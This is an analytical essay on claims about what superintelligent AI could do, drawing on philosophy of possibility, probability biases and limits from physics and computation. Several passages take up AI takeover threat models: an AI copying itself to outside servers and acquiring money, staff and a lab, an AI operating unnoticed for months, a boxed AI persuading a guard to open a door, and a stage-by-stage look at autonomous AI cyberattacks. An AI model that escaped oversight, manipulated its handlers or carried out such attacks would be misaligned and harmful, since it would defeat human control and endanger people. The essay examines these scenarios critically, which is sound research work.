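# Imagined and demonstrated capabilities in arguments about superintelligent AI

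## What does it mean to say that an AI could do something?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, so arguments about its dangers rely on claims about what it could do, such as outwitting any human defence or inventing within months what would otherwise take engineers centuries. Critics often reply that these feats are science fiction. The two sides frequently mean different things by "could", so it helps to distinguish the meanings before asking who is right.

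*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the book's online supplement, argues that a superhuman AI running a biology laboratory could build microscopic factories that live on sunlight and copy themselves. A reader might take this claim as an exercise in imagination, a statement about physics or an engineering forecast, and each reading would need different evidence.

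### Five senses of "could"

The philosopher David Lewis explained why the meaning of "can" shifts so easily. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), he held that to say something can happen is to say that it is consistent with certain facts, and that context usually settles which facts. Lewis wrote that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because the ape's larynx and nervous system rule it out and his own don't. But if the relevant facts include that he never learnt Finnish, he can't speak it either. Both statements about Lewis are true, and the mistake is to move from one to the other without noticing that the relevant facts have changed.

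Claims about AI slide in the same way, between at least five senses.

| Sense | Definition | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Someone can imagine or describe it without an evident contradiction | A coherent description |
| Physically possible | It is consistent with the laws of nature, whatever the time and resources needed | A calculation from known physics, or an existence proof (a real case, often from biology, of something of the same kind) |
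| Feasible | A stated agent can achieve it with stated knowledge, resources, access and time | A worked-out route with its costs, or a strong record on closely similar tasks |
| Demonstrated in a test | A system has done it under described conditions that others can check | The result itself, with enough detail to check it |
| Demonstrated in ordinary use | A system does it in normal work, with the tools, permissions and disturbances found there | Records of deployment |

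Anything a system has done is feasible for that system, and therefore also physically possible and conceivable. But a feat can be conceivable or physically possible without being feasible for a given system. The lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that a feat is infeasible, since perhaps nobody has tried it, or testers went about it badly.

Feasibility causes most of the trouble, because calling something feasible means little until the agent and the circumstances are specified. Lewis's account is also too generous for this purpose. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that never having learnt Finnish is logically compatible with speaking it, so if compatibility were enough, Lewis would have the ability to speak Finnish, which he says he lacks. On the same reading, almost any program could do almost anything. A program that prints random characters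 might one day print a correct proof of a hard theorem, but nobody would say it had the ability to prove theorems. Ability requires some reliability. Harding and Sharadin include this requirement in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because it is not obvious what counts as trying for a language model. In practice, testers have to get the model to attempt the task, through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated runs. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a capable system look incapable.

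What an AI could do depends as much on its circumstances as on the system itself. A model that can only answer questions in a text window could do far less than the same model with a budget, a robotic laboratory and five years. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluation should specify about its subject: the version of the system, the means of access, the settings, the auxiliary tools, the limit on queries or computation, and the hardware. The list is meant for tests, but a claim that some future system could do something needs most of the same details, and such claims often omit them.

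Carro and colleagues also distinguish capability evaluations from studies of what a system does once people are using it, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a good score on a reasoning test does not establish reliable planning or tool use. A test of a dangerous ability matters only to the extent that the ability carries over to the environment, tools and permissions in question. The same paper notes that testing abilities one at a time can also understate what the deployed system will do, because several moderate abilities may combine into effective action inside a suitable workflow.

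"Could" does not mean "would" in any of these senses. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke, recorded in the LessWrong wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Someone who predicts them has skipped the question of whether the superintelligence would want to make them. The rest of this discussion covers only what AI systems are able to do.

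### Three examples

Faster-than-light travel is conceivable. Lewis thought that careful authors had written perfectly consistent stories about time travel, and supposed that one might defend the hypothesis of faster-than-light particles in a similar way. On the standard understanding of relativity, though, the energy needed to accelerate an object with mass grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. Unless that physics is wrong or has a loophole, faster-than-light travel is conceivable but not physically possible, however intelligent the traveller is.

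There is better evidence for the self-replicating solar-powered machine. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers algae as an existence proof, since they are about a micron wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Algae do show that machines of roughly that kind are possible, but the supplement also describes replicators made of diamond-like materials, which no organism closely resembles. The case for those rests on calculation and depends on the outcome of a long dispute over molecular nanotechnology, which needs its own treatment.

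Neither algae nor calculations show that a given designer could produce such a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed, and that early smarter-than-human systems might not get near the physical limits. They call it "our best guess" that a superintelligence could do it, based on their further judgements that the problem is mostly one of thinking and that the testing phase need not be long. The alga-like version is therefore physically possible, but whether a superintelligence could build such a machine is conjecture, and no AI system has demonstrated that ability.

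Ten years ago, the claim that an AI could produce a machine-checked proof of an open conjecture was a forecast about feasibility. It now describes a demonstrated capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists among recent AI results a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. This is an unusually clear demonstration of capability, because a correct proof produced in a test is also correct outside it.

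Whether an AI could do something in ordinary use depends partly on price. Genewein and colleagues describe a future, not yet reached, in which almost anyone could launch such runs for a few dollars. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Many more people could therefore afford to have a system do something, even if the system got no better at it.

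The proof is at best weak evidence that an AI could build the factory. A computer can check a proof without building anything, but someone or something has to find out whether a new kind of microscopic machine works in a physical medium.

### Defining superintelligence

The claim about microscopic factories depends a good deal on what counts as a superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that Arbital's *Superintelligent* quotes as the origin of the concept. Nick Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Both definitions compare the machine with individual people, which sets a lower bar than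 it may seem to, because no individual builds an airliner or a chip factory alone.

Genewein and colleagues define "artificial superintelligence" by comparison with organisations, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The system must do so across virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes narrow systems such as the Go program AlphaGo, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. In round figures, that means matching at least 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year.

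The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, which keeps the standard they set from rising as tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could in the extreme case pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that it might not be able to make, for example, nanobots that rearrange matter at will. Writers who are more worried about superintelligence also accept that it would have limits. Arbital describes it as bounded, but compares it to a supernova, whose heat is also bounded but far beyond what a flame-retardant suit could withstand. By Arbital's standard, a superintelligence need not find the best possible plan, but humans should not expect to find a better one that it has missed.

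All of these definitions stipulate an ability. They specify when the word applies, but they do not show that any system has the ability or will come to have it. Suppose a company builds a system that meets the DeepMind standard. By definition, the system can match what 30,000 coordinated chemists, biologists and engineers could have achieved between 2010 and 2020. Nobody knows whether those experts could have built the test case, a self-replicating solar-powered factory of a new design, so the definition alone doesn't establish that the system could build one. One could write the factory into the definition, but then the claim would be true by stipulation, and all the doubt would be about whether such a system will ever exist.

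Proponents need to explain why being better than us at nearly everything would make an AI able to do a particular thing that we have never done. Their usual answer, the general-capability argument, is that enough general ability makes success at a task predictable even when nobody can name the method.

### Where the dispute came from

The argument starts with Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated AI as a danger as well as a benefit, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience.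 Maciej Ceglowski, in a talk published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), broke Bostrom's case into six premises, the first being that thinking minds exist. He granted that there is no reason to assume the upper limit of intelligence is near the human level. But he said we don't know how to answer the empirical question of whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, criticized what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He put the chance of a superhuman AI takeover above zero, though very low. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restated the case for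 alarm in 2025. Its supplement says that the argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and another page, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, calls the specific technologies in the book's closing scenario speculative but maintains that a superintelligence would operate close to the physical limits.

Sceptics argue that a description of a feat, however detailed, does not show that anything can perform it, and that defining superintelligence to include the ability only assumes the point in dispute. They want claims about AI to rest on what systems have done under conditions others can check, because developing working technology takes data, experiments and time as well as thought.

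Proponents hold that a system better than the best human organisations at nearly every cognitive task would find methods that no human can list beforehand, so anyone who demands separate proof of each feat misunderstands what such a system is. They add that the first demonstration of a capability that could kill everyone may come too late to be useful.

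## Does a detailed, imaginable scenario show that the thing is possible?

In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume stated the maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He concluded that a golden mountain could exist because we can picture one, and that a mountain without a valley is impossible because we can't. In his later *Enquiry*, he added that the imagination is less free than it seems, because it can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink what experience supplies. Someone who pictures a microscopic factory that copies itself has shrunk a familiar factory in thought, without accounting for how matter behaves at that size.

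Even if Hume was right, his principle is too weak for arguments about AI. It concerns what philosophers now call metaphysical possibility, which is roughly whether the world could have been a certain way at all, perhaps under different laws of nature. Faster-than-light travel may well be possible in this sense, but that doesn't mean an engineer could build a ship capable of it.

The principle also has counterexamples. The best known come from Saul Kripke, who argued in the 1970s that some things we seem able to imagine are not possible under any laws of nature. For example, we seem able to imagine water turning out not to be H2O. But if being H2O is what makes something water, then a liquid with a different composition would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same, and we have only imagined some other liquid filling the rivers. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, a paper that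 defends imagination as a guide to possibility, describes the general mistake as taking a scene that supports one claim to support a different, closely related claim.

Later philosophers kept Hume's link between conceivability and possibility but set a stricter standard for conceiving. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993 that something is conceivable to a person who can imagine a world that they take to verify it, where a "world" is complete in space, time and contents. He treated this as evidence of possibility, not proof. In a 2002 paper, David Chalmers distinguished negative conceivability, which means finding no contradiction in a claim, from positive conceivability, which means imagining a specific arrangement of things in which the claim is true. Negative conceivability is easy to achieve. Most people can find no contradiction in an unsettled mathematical conjecture or in its denial, yet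 one of the two must be impossible. Chalmers held that ideal conceivability, which no further reasoning would overturn, does entail possibility, with qualifications to handle Kripke's cases. Most claims about what a superintelligence could do have passed only the weakest of these tests, which is that the listener hasn't noticed a contradiction.

### Transparent iron and the persuaded guard

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1998 that nobody passes Yablo's test when a possibility is remote from ordinary experience. He still accepted that a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that whatever exists is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* notes that most philosophers accept the inference from actual to possible, but that it is only of limited help with unrealised possibilities.

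*Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) retells Van Inwagen's example of transparent iron. We can vividly imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize, thanking everyone who helped in the long struggle to create transparent iron, and holding up what looks like a sheet of glass. But the scene could just as well be a hoax or a spoof of the ceremony. To rule those out, we would have to imagine how iron atoms could be arranged to let light through, which the scene doesn't show.

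Van Inwagen made the same point about a naturally purple cow. Philosophers say confidently that there could be one, without asking whether DNA could code for any chemically possible purple pigment and still be cow DNA. Any hidden impossibility would be in the chemistry, which a mental picture of a purple cow doesn't include.

Suppose a novelist writes that a superintelligence, able to communicate only through a text screen, can get any guard to open any door. The guard refuses, the machine prints a paragraph, and the guard reads it, turns pale and reaches for the keys. This scene has the same problem as the Nobel ceremony. It would equally fit a guard who was lonely, had taken a bribe or had misunderstood the orders. To imagine a world in which the machine could persuade *any* guard, the novelist would have to compose the paragraph, or a method for composing one, and explain why it works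 on people with different temperaments and instructions, including those who refuse to read it. Perhaps no such method exists, and the novelist could still write the same scene.

A more modest claim, that a machine could talk one guard into opening one door, needs no such detail, because swindlers have talked their way past guards before. Van Inwagen's critics use similar contrasts. Heimir Geirsson objected that van Inwagen's standard would rule out knowledge we plainly have. We don't need to work out whether Jackie would still have married Onassis to know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* also dismisses the demand for details about Kennedy, but reports real uncertainty about the cow. It proposes that we may leave a detail blank, trusting that it could be filled in somehow, when the imagined case is sufficiently analogous to cases we know.

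That seems right, and it explains why the modest claim about guards is better supported than the universal one. Known cases directly support the modest claim, but the nearest cases to the universal claim are confidence tricksters, who succeed with some people and fail with others. A proponent will answer that a superintelligence would be far better at this than any trickster. That may be true, but the argument then depends on how far the analogy with tricksters can be extended, and the scene with the keys gives no evidence about that.

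Van Inwagen's argument gives sceptics about AI little support, though. He compares logic to a map that labels some islands uninhabitable, but not necessarily all the uninhabitable ones, so the lack of a label doesn't show whether an island is habitable. He also points out that remote possibility claims often have rivals that are just as easy to imagine. We can easily imagine a machine that could defeat any defence anyone could build, and just as easily a defence that would hold against any machine anyone could build. At most one of these is possible, and we can't tell which by imagining them.

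### Possible for all anyone knows

The question is hard partly because "possible" can describe either the world or the limits of the speaker's knowledge. For all most readers know, the thousandth decimal digit of pi could be a 4. It is a 9 and could not have been anything else. Philosophers call "possible for all I know" epistemic possibility, and *The Epistemology of Modality* lists it separately from the metaphysical, physical, technological and practical kinds.

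People who say that a superintelligence might be able to persuade anyone often mean only that nobody has shown this to be impossible. Nobody had shown perpetual-motion machines to be impossible either, before physicists understood the conservation of energy. Such epistemic possibilities depend on what people know, so there are more of them for someone who knows little about a subject, and they disappear as people learn more, even if nothing else in the world changes.

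An argument can go wrong by moving from "nobody can rule this out" to "this is possible", and then to "there is a real chance of this". The first step treats ignorance as a fact about the world, and the second adds a probability without support. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they conclude that a machine couldn't do something because nobody can say how it would. An open question may still deserve attention, depending on how likely the scenario is and what is at stake.

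### Why added detail persuades

A natural response to van Inwagen is to add detail to the story. The right kind of detail, such as the atomic structure of the iron, does help show that the thing is possible. But every added detail also has to be true, so it can only make the story less probable, even though readers tend to find a more detailed story more probable.

The classic evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which tested whether people follow the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.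 The second answer has to be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. This error, known as the conjunction fallacy, persisted when another group was asked which statement they would bet on if a winning bet paid $10, with 56% still choosing wrongly. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same error.

Their experiments on forecasting are closer to arguments about AI. In April 1982 they asked some students to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although the first question covered every possible cause and the whole continent.

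Experts did no better. That July, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together had to be less likely than the suspension alone.

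Wording affects how people answer the Linda question. They may hear "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answers make sense, and Tversky and Kahneman found that the error becomes much less common when people are asked for numbers of cases instead of probabilities. But this kind of misreading doesn't explain the Istanbul result. As Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group there saw only one of the statements, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a cause makes its effect easy to believe. People start from how likely a break in relations would be *if* Russia invaded, and don't allow enough for the chance that it wouldn't.

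In a takeover story, each event makes the next one possible. The AI copies itself to outside servers, which lets it earn money, then hire people, then rent a laboratory. Because each event makes the next seem natural, a reader can easily judge how coherent the story is instead of how likely it is. Yudkowsky made this point years before he co-wrote such a story, when he asked readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions.

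Tversky and Kahneman also describe a bias that works against the sceptics. People overrate an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A reader may therefore overrate a particular takeover story. But a plan for keeping an AI under control is also a series of likely steps, so the same reader may overrate it and pay too little attention to the many unlikely ways it could fail.

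### Steps and routes

Suppose an AI takeover story requires six events, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26, so the story will probably not come true even though each step is likely.

Suppose there are ten possible routes to a takeover, each with a 0.1 probability of success. If they are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.65. Someone could therefore concede that each scenario is improbable and still expect a takeover.

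That figure depends on the routes being independent, and they may not be. Suppose all ten require the AI to operate for months without anyone noticing, and the probability that it can do so is 0.2. If it can, each route has an independent 0.5 chance of working, and if it can't, none of them works. Each route still has a probability of 0.1, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or just under 0.2. Adding a hundred more routes with the same requirement would not raise it above 0.2, because they would all fail if anyone noticed the AI.

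Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps can make a similar error in the other direction and underestimate the plan's chance of success. An AI clever enough to manage the first step is more likely to manage the rest, so the probability given to each later step should assume that the earlier ones succeeded. A story also describes only one method for each step, whereas a real agent would try another if the first failed. If each of the six steps had a second, independent method that also worked with a probability of 0.8, each step would succeed with a probability of 0.96 and the whole plan with a probability of about 0.78.

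### The takeover story and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book's online supplement, on the page *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they chose the scenario because it is plausible and was easy to write. They agree that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and they don't present the story as a forecast. They wanted to tie together the abstract arguments of the book's first part with an illustration, because some readers find the danger more real when they can picture one way it could happen. They set the story close to the present only because a later setting would have needed more invention.

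They also think a truer story would have been less convincing. Someone explaining social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, would have sounded absurd. The real future will probably be full of odd details too, so they describe their own tidier story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". This fits what Tversky and Kahneman found. If this view is correct, the smoothness of a scenario is no evidence that it could happen, and strangeness is a poor reason to reject it.

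They argue that many paths lead to the same endpoint, and that when almost all paths do, one can predict the endpoint without knowing the path, much as one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Ten or a hundred stories would have made the point better, but they had room only to sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in learning or memory produces a new kind of AI. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the last, AI spreads gradually through the economy while people patch problems as they arise, until on an ordinary day the world passes the point where AIs acting together could cut humans out.

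These openings differ in how the world comes to have very powerful AI, but they don't give separate grounds for thinking that such an AI would win. The gradual version simply states that the world crosses a threshold beyond which the AIs would succeed. The three openings are therefore more like the ten routes with a shared requirement than the ten independent ones. If there is no such threshold, or if it lies far beyond anything people build, all three fail. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But the dispute is about whether it is unrealistic for an AI to have so little power, and exchanging stories won't settle that.

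Dubber and Lazar published *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* in 2025, a few months before the book came out. In it, they criticised earlier work of this kind, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, for concentrating on showing that catastrophe is conceivable and giving little guidance on what to do. They found the same gap in more recent surveys of AI risk, which describe an AI acquiring the wrong goals and large-scale damage following, but don't specify how. Dubber and Lazar take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and they worry that vague accounts leave people free to conclude that they can wait for clearer signs.

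The book argues that disaster is the likely result, so "conceivable" would be too weak a description of its claim. The complaint about mechanism is harder to answer, because a government could accept a sound argument that a superintelligence would find *some* way to win and still not know which defence to build first.

Stories can help show that something is possible. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios but accept that they can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. A single route sets a lower bound, because an outcome must be at least as probable as any one way of reaching it. Showing feasibility is harder, because it requires evidence that each step can be done and that the same agent could do them in sequence. Describing the steps in a story doesn't provide that evidence, but it can reveal a step that nobody knows how to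 do.

Dubber and Lazar do this for a cyberattack carried out entirely by AI. They take a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages and look for existing AI tools that can handle each one. As of mid-2025, they found examples for the first six. The weak point was the last stage, where the system has to decide for itself what to do inside the target network. They call a reliable way of doing this a technical possibility and not yet a fact. This analysis is more useful than a vivid story because testers can use it to decide what to look for. Dubber and Lazar also say that the remaining problem is mainly integration, and that the world will "almost certainly" face such weapons long before superintelligence. Their examples partly support that forecast, but they come from separate tools, which may work individually and still fail when a single system has to run them all without help.

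## What do physics and the theory of computation rule out?

A scenario that breaks a law of nature or contradicts a mathematical theorem is impossible, so nobody needs to estimate its probability. Some limits apply to any mind, and Genewein and colleagues list the main ones for a superintelligence, from thermodynamics to logic. They warn that these limits seldom determine whether such a system could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

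### Energy, distance and matter

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Speed of light | No signal travels faster than c | At least three minutes from Earth to Mars |
| Bremermann's limit | A mass m processes at most mc²/h bits a second | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for one kilogram |
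| Bekenstein bound | A sphere of radius R and energy E holds at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within ten centimetres |

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit always gives off a minimum amount of heat, because it forces a device that could have been in either of two states into one. At room temperature, a data centre drawing a gigawatt could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Existing computers are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. An operation erases many bits, but even if each one erased a thousand, the chip would still use about 250,000 times the minimum. A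 colder computer would need less energy per bit, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit altogether.

The speed of light matters most for very large systems. Light travels ten centimetres in one step of a processor that takes three billion steps a second. A message between two halves of a mind on opposite sides of the Earth would take at least 67 milliseconds along the surface, during which each processor could take 200 million steps. A planet-sized system would therefore have to work more like an organisation than like one fast thinker. Still, the fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, about three million times slower than light, so this limit also leaves machines plenty of room to be faster than humans.

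Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound are so far beyond current engineering that they rule out almost nothing anyone has proposed. Genewein and colleagues add a less precise limit on manipulating matter, which is that some arrangements of atoms we can describe without contradiction could not exist in a finite space with finite energy. Van Inwagen's transparent iron may be one of them.

### Problems no program can solve

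In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "loops". Either output would be wrong, so the decider can't exist.

Turing's theorem concerns an idealised computer, the Turing machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can represent any computation. In *What is a Computer?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow extends the idea even to an auction arriving at a price. If the thesis is right, the theorem applies to a superintelligence as much as to a laptop.

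The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still settle particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration determined whether each two-symbol, five-state Turing machine eventually stops when started on a blank tape, and proved that the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Takeover stories don't usually need a general solution. Defenders might want one, but a related result, Rice's theorem, means that no checker can determine for every possible program whether it will ever do something harmful.

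The theoretical ideal of intelligence is also uncomputable, so no computer can achieve it. Genewein and colleagues take this ideal to be AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent does better on average across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing for modest gains.

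### Problems that take too long

Other problems are solvable in principle but might take longer than the age of the universe to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, although checking a proposed group is easy. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest of them have no fast general method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

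The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so 300 variables give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

P ≠ NP is still unproved, but AI has recently refuted a stronger conjecture. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) judged that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove a stronger version of the hypothesis in the near future. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved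 both versions. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than cn for any fixed c greater than zero.

Some supposed limits on computation only reflect what people have failed to find. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a two-year-old note on why he believed P ≠ NP. His first reason was that many people had looked for a fast method and failed, though he acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. He was more convinced by the fact that a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

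However, the new algorithm has no direct practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that even the best version in OpenAI's paper tries every combination when the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The result also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Fortnow notes that the best known exact methods still need roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

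Worst-case hardness often doesn't matter in practice, because it guarantees only that some inputs are hard. The inputs people care about tend to have structure that a program can exploit. For example, chip designers routinely use solvers on 3-SAT-like problems with millions of variables. An approximate answer may also be much easier to find than a perfect one. If going directly between two cities is never longer than going via a third, a method from the 1970s quickly finds a route through all the cities that is at most 50% longer than the shortest. In 2006 researchers even found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

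Chess programs beat the best humans without examining every possible sequence of moves. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) himself describes how rules of thumb cut such searches down, but he overlooks this in part of his argument against AI catastrophe. He estimates that chess has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, too many for any computer to examine. He argues that an AI trying to eliminate every possible obstacle to its goal would face even more possibilities, since it would have to allow for termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and so on without end. But an AI would only need to eliminate the obstacles that actually got in its way.

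Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that we would still need P = NP to solve. He makes an exception for breaking codes, because an almost correct key is useless and a good cipher has no structure that an attacker can exploit. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. If trying each one erased a single bit at room temperature, trying them all would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, while the Sun will emit only about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. A quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, but that would take 10²² years at a billion steps a second. To read a message encrypted with such a key, a superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or get the key from someone who had it.

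### Chaos and prediction

Better reasoning can't always make up for missing information. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would need experiments to gain knowledge, and it might face intractable prediction problems in systems that are chaotic or involve other agents. It could also lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player who has only a king left will normally lose to a competent player with a king and queen.

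In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size Δ, so the prediction horizon is

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose an error in a weather forecast grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every two days, so that 1/λ is two days. Measurements a thousand times finer would then extend the forecast horizon by 2 × ln 1000, or about 14 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 14 days, and extending the horizon by a year would take measurements about 10⁷⁹ times finer.

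Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere. Errors in small eddies also grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so finer measurements improve forecasts less than the formula implies. A superintelligence could probably forecast better than today's weather services, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year.

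Heylighen argues more broadly that noisy data about chaotic processes can give only limited insight, so extra reasoning brings diminishing returns when the subject is people, markets or ecosystems. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable data on the passing feelings and circumstances that make the difference. He concludes that computation alone is unlikely to give an AI the near-omniscience that catastrophe scenarios assume.

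He is right about prediction, but an agent can often succeed without it. A householder can fit a lock without knowing when a burglar will come, and an engineer can build a bridge to withstand a storm without knowing its date. An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving. Sensitivity to small disturbances can even help, because a small push then has a large effect. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with small amounts of fuel and several passes of the Moon.

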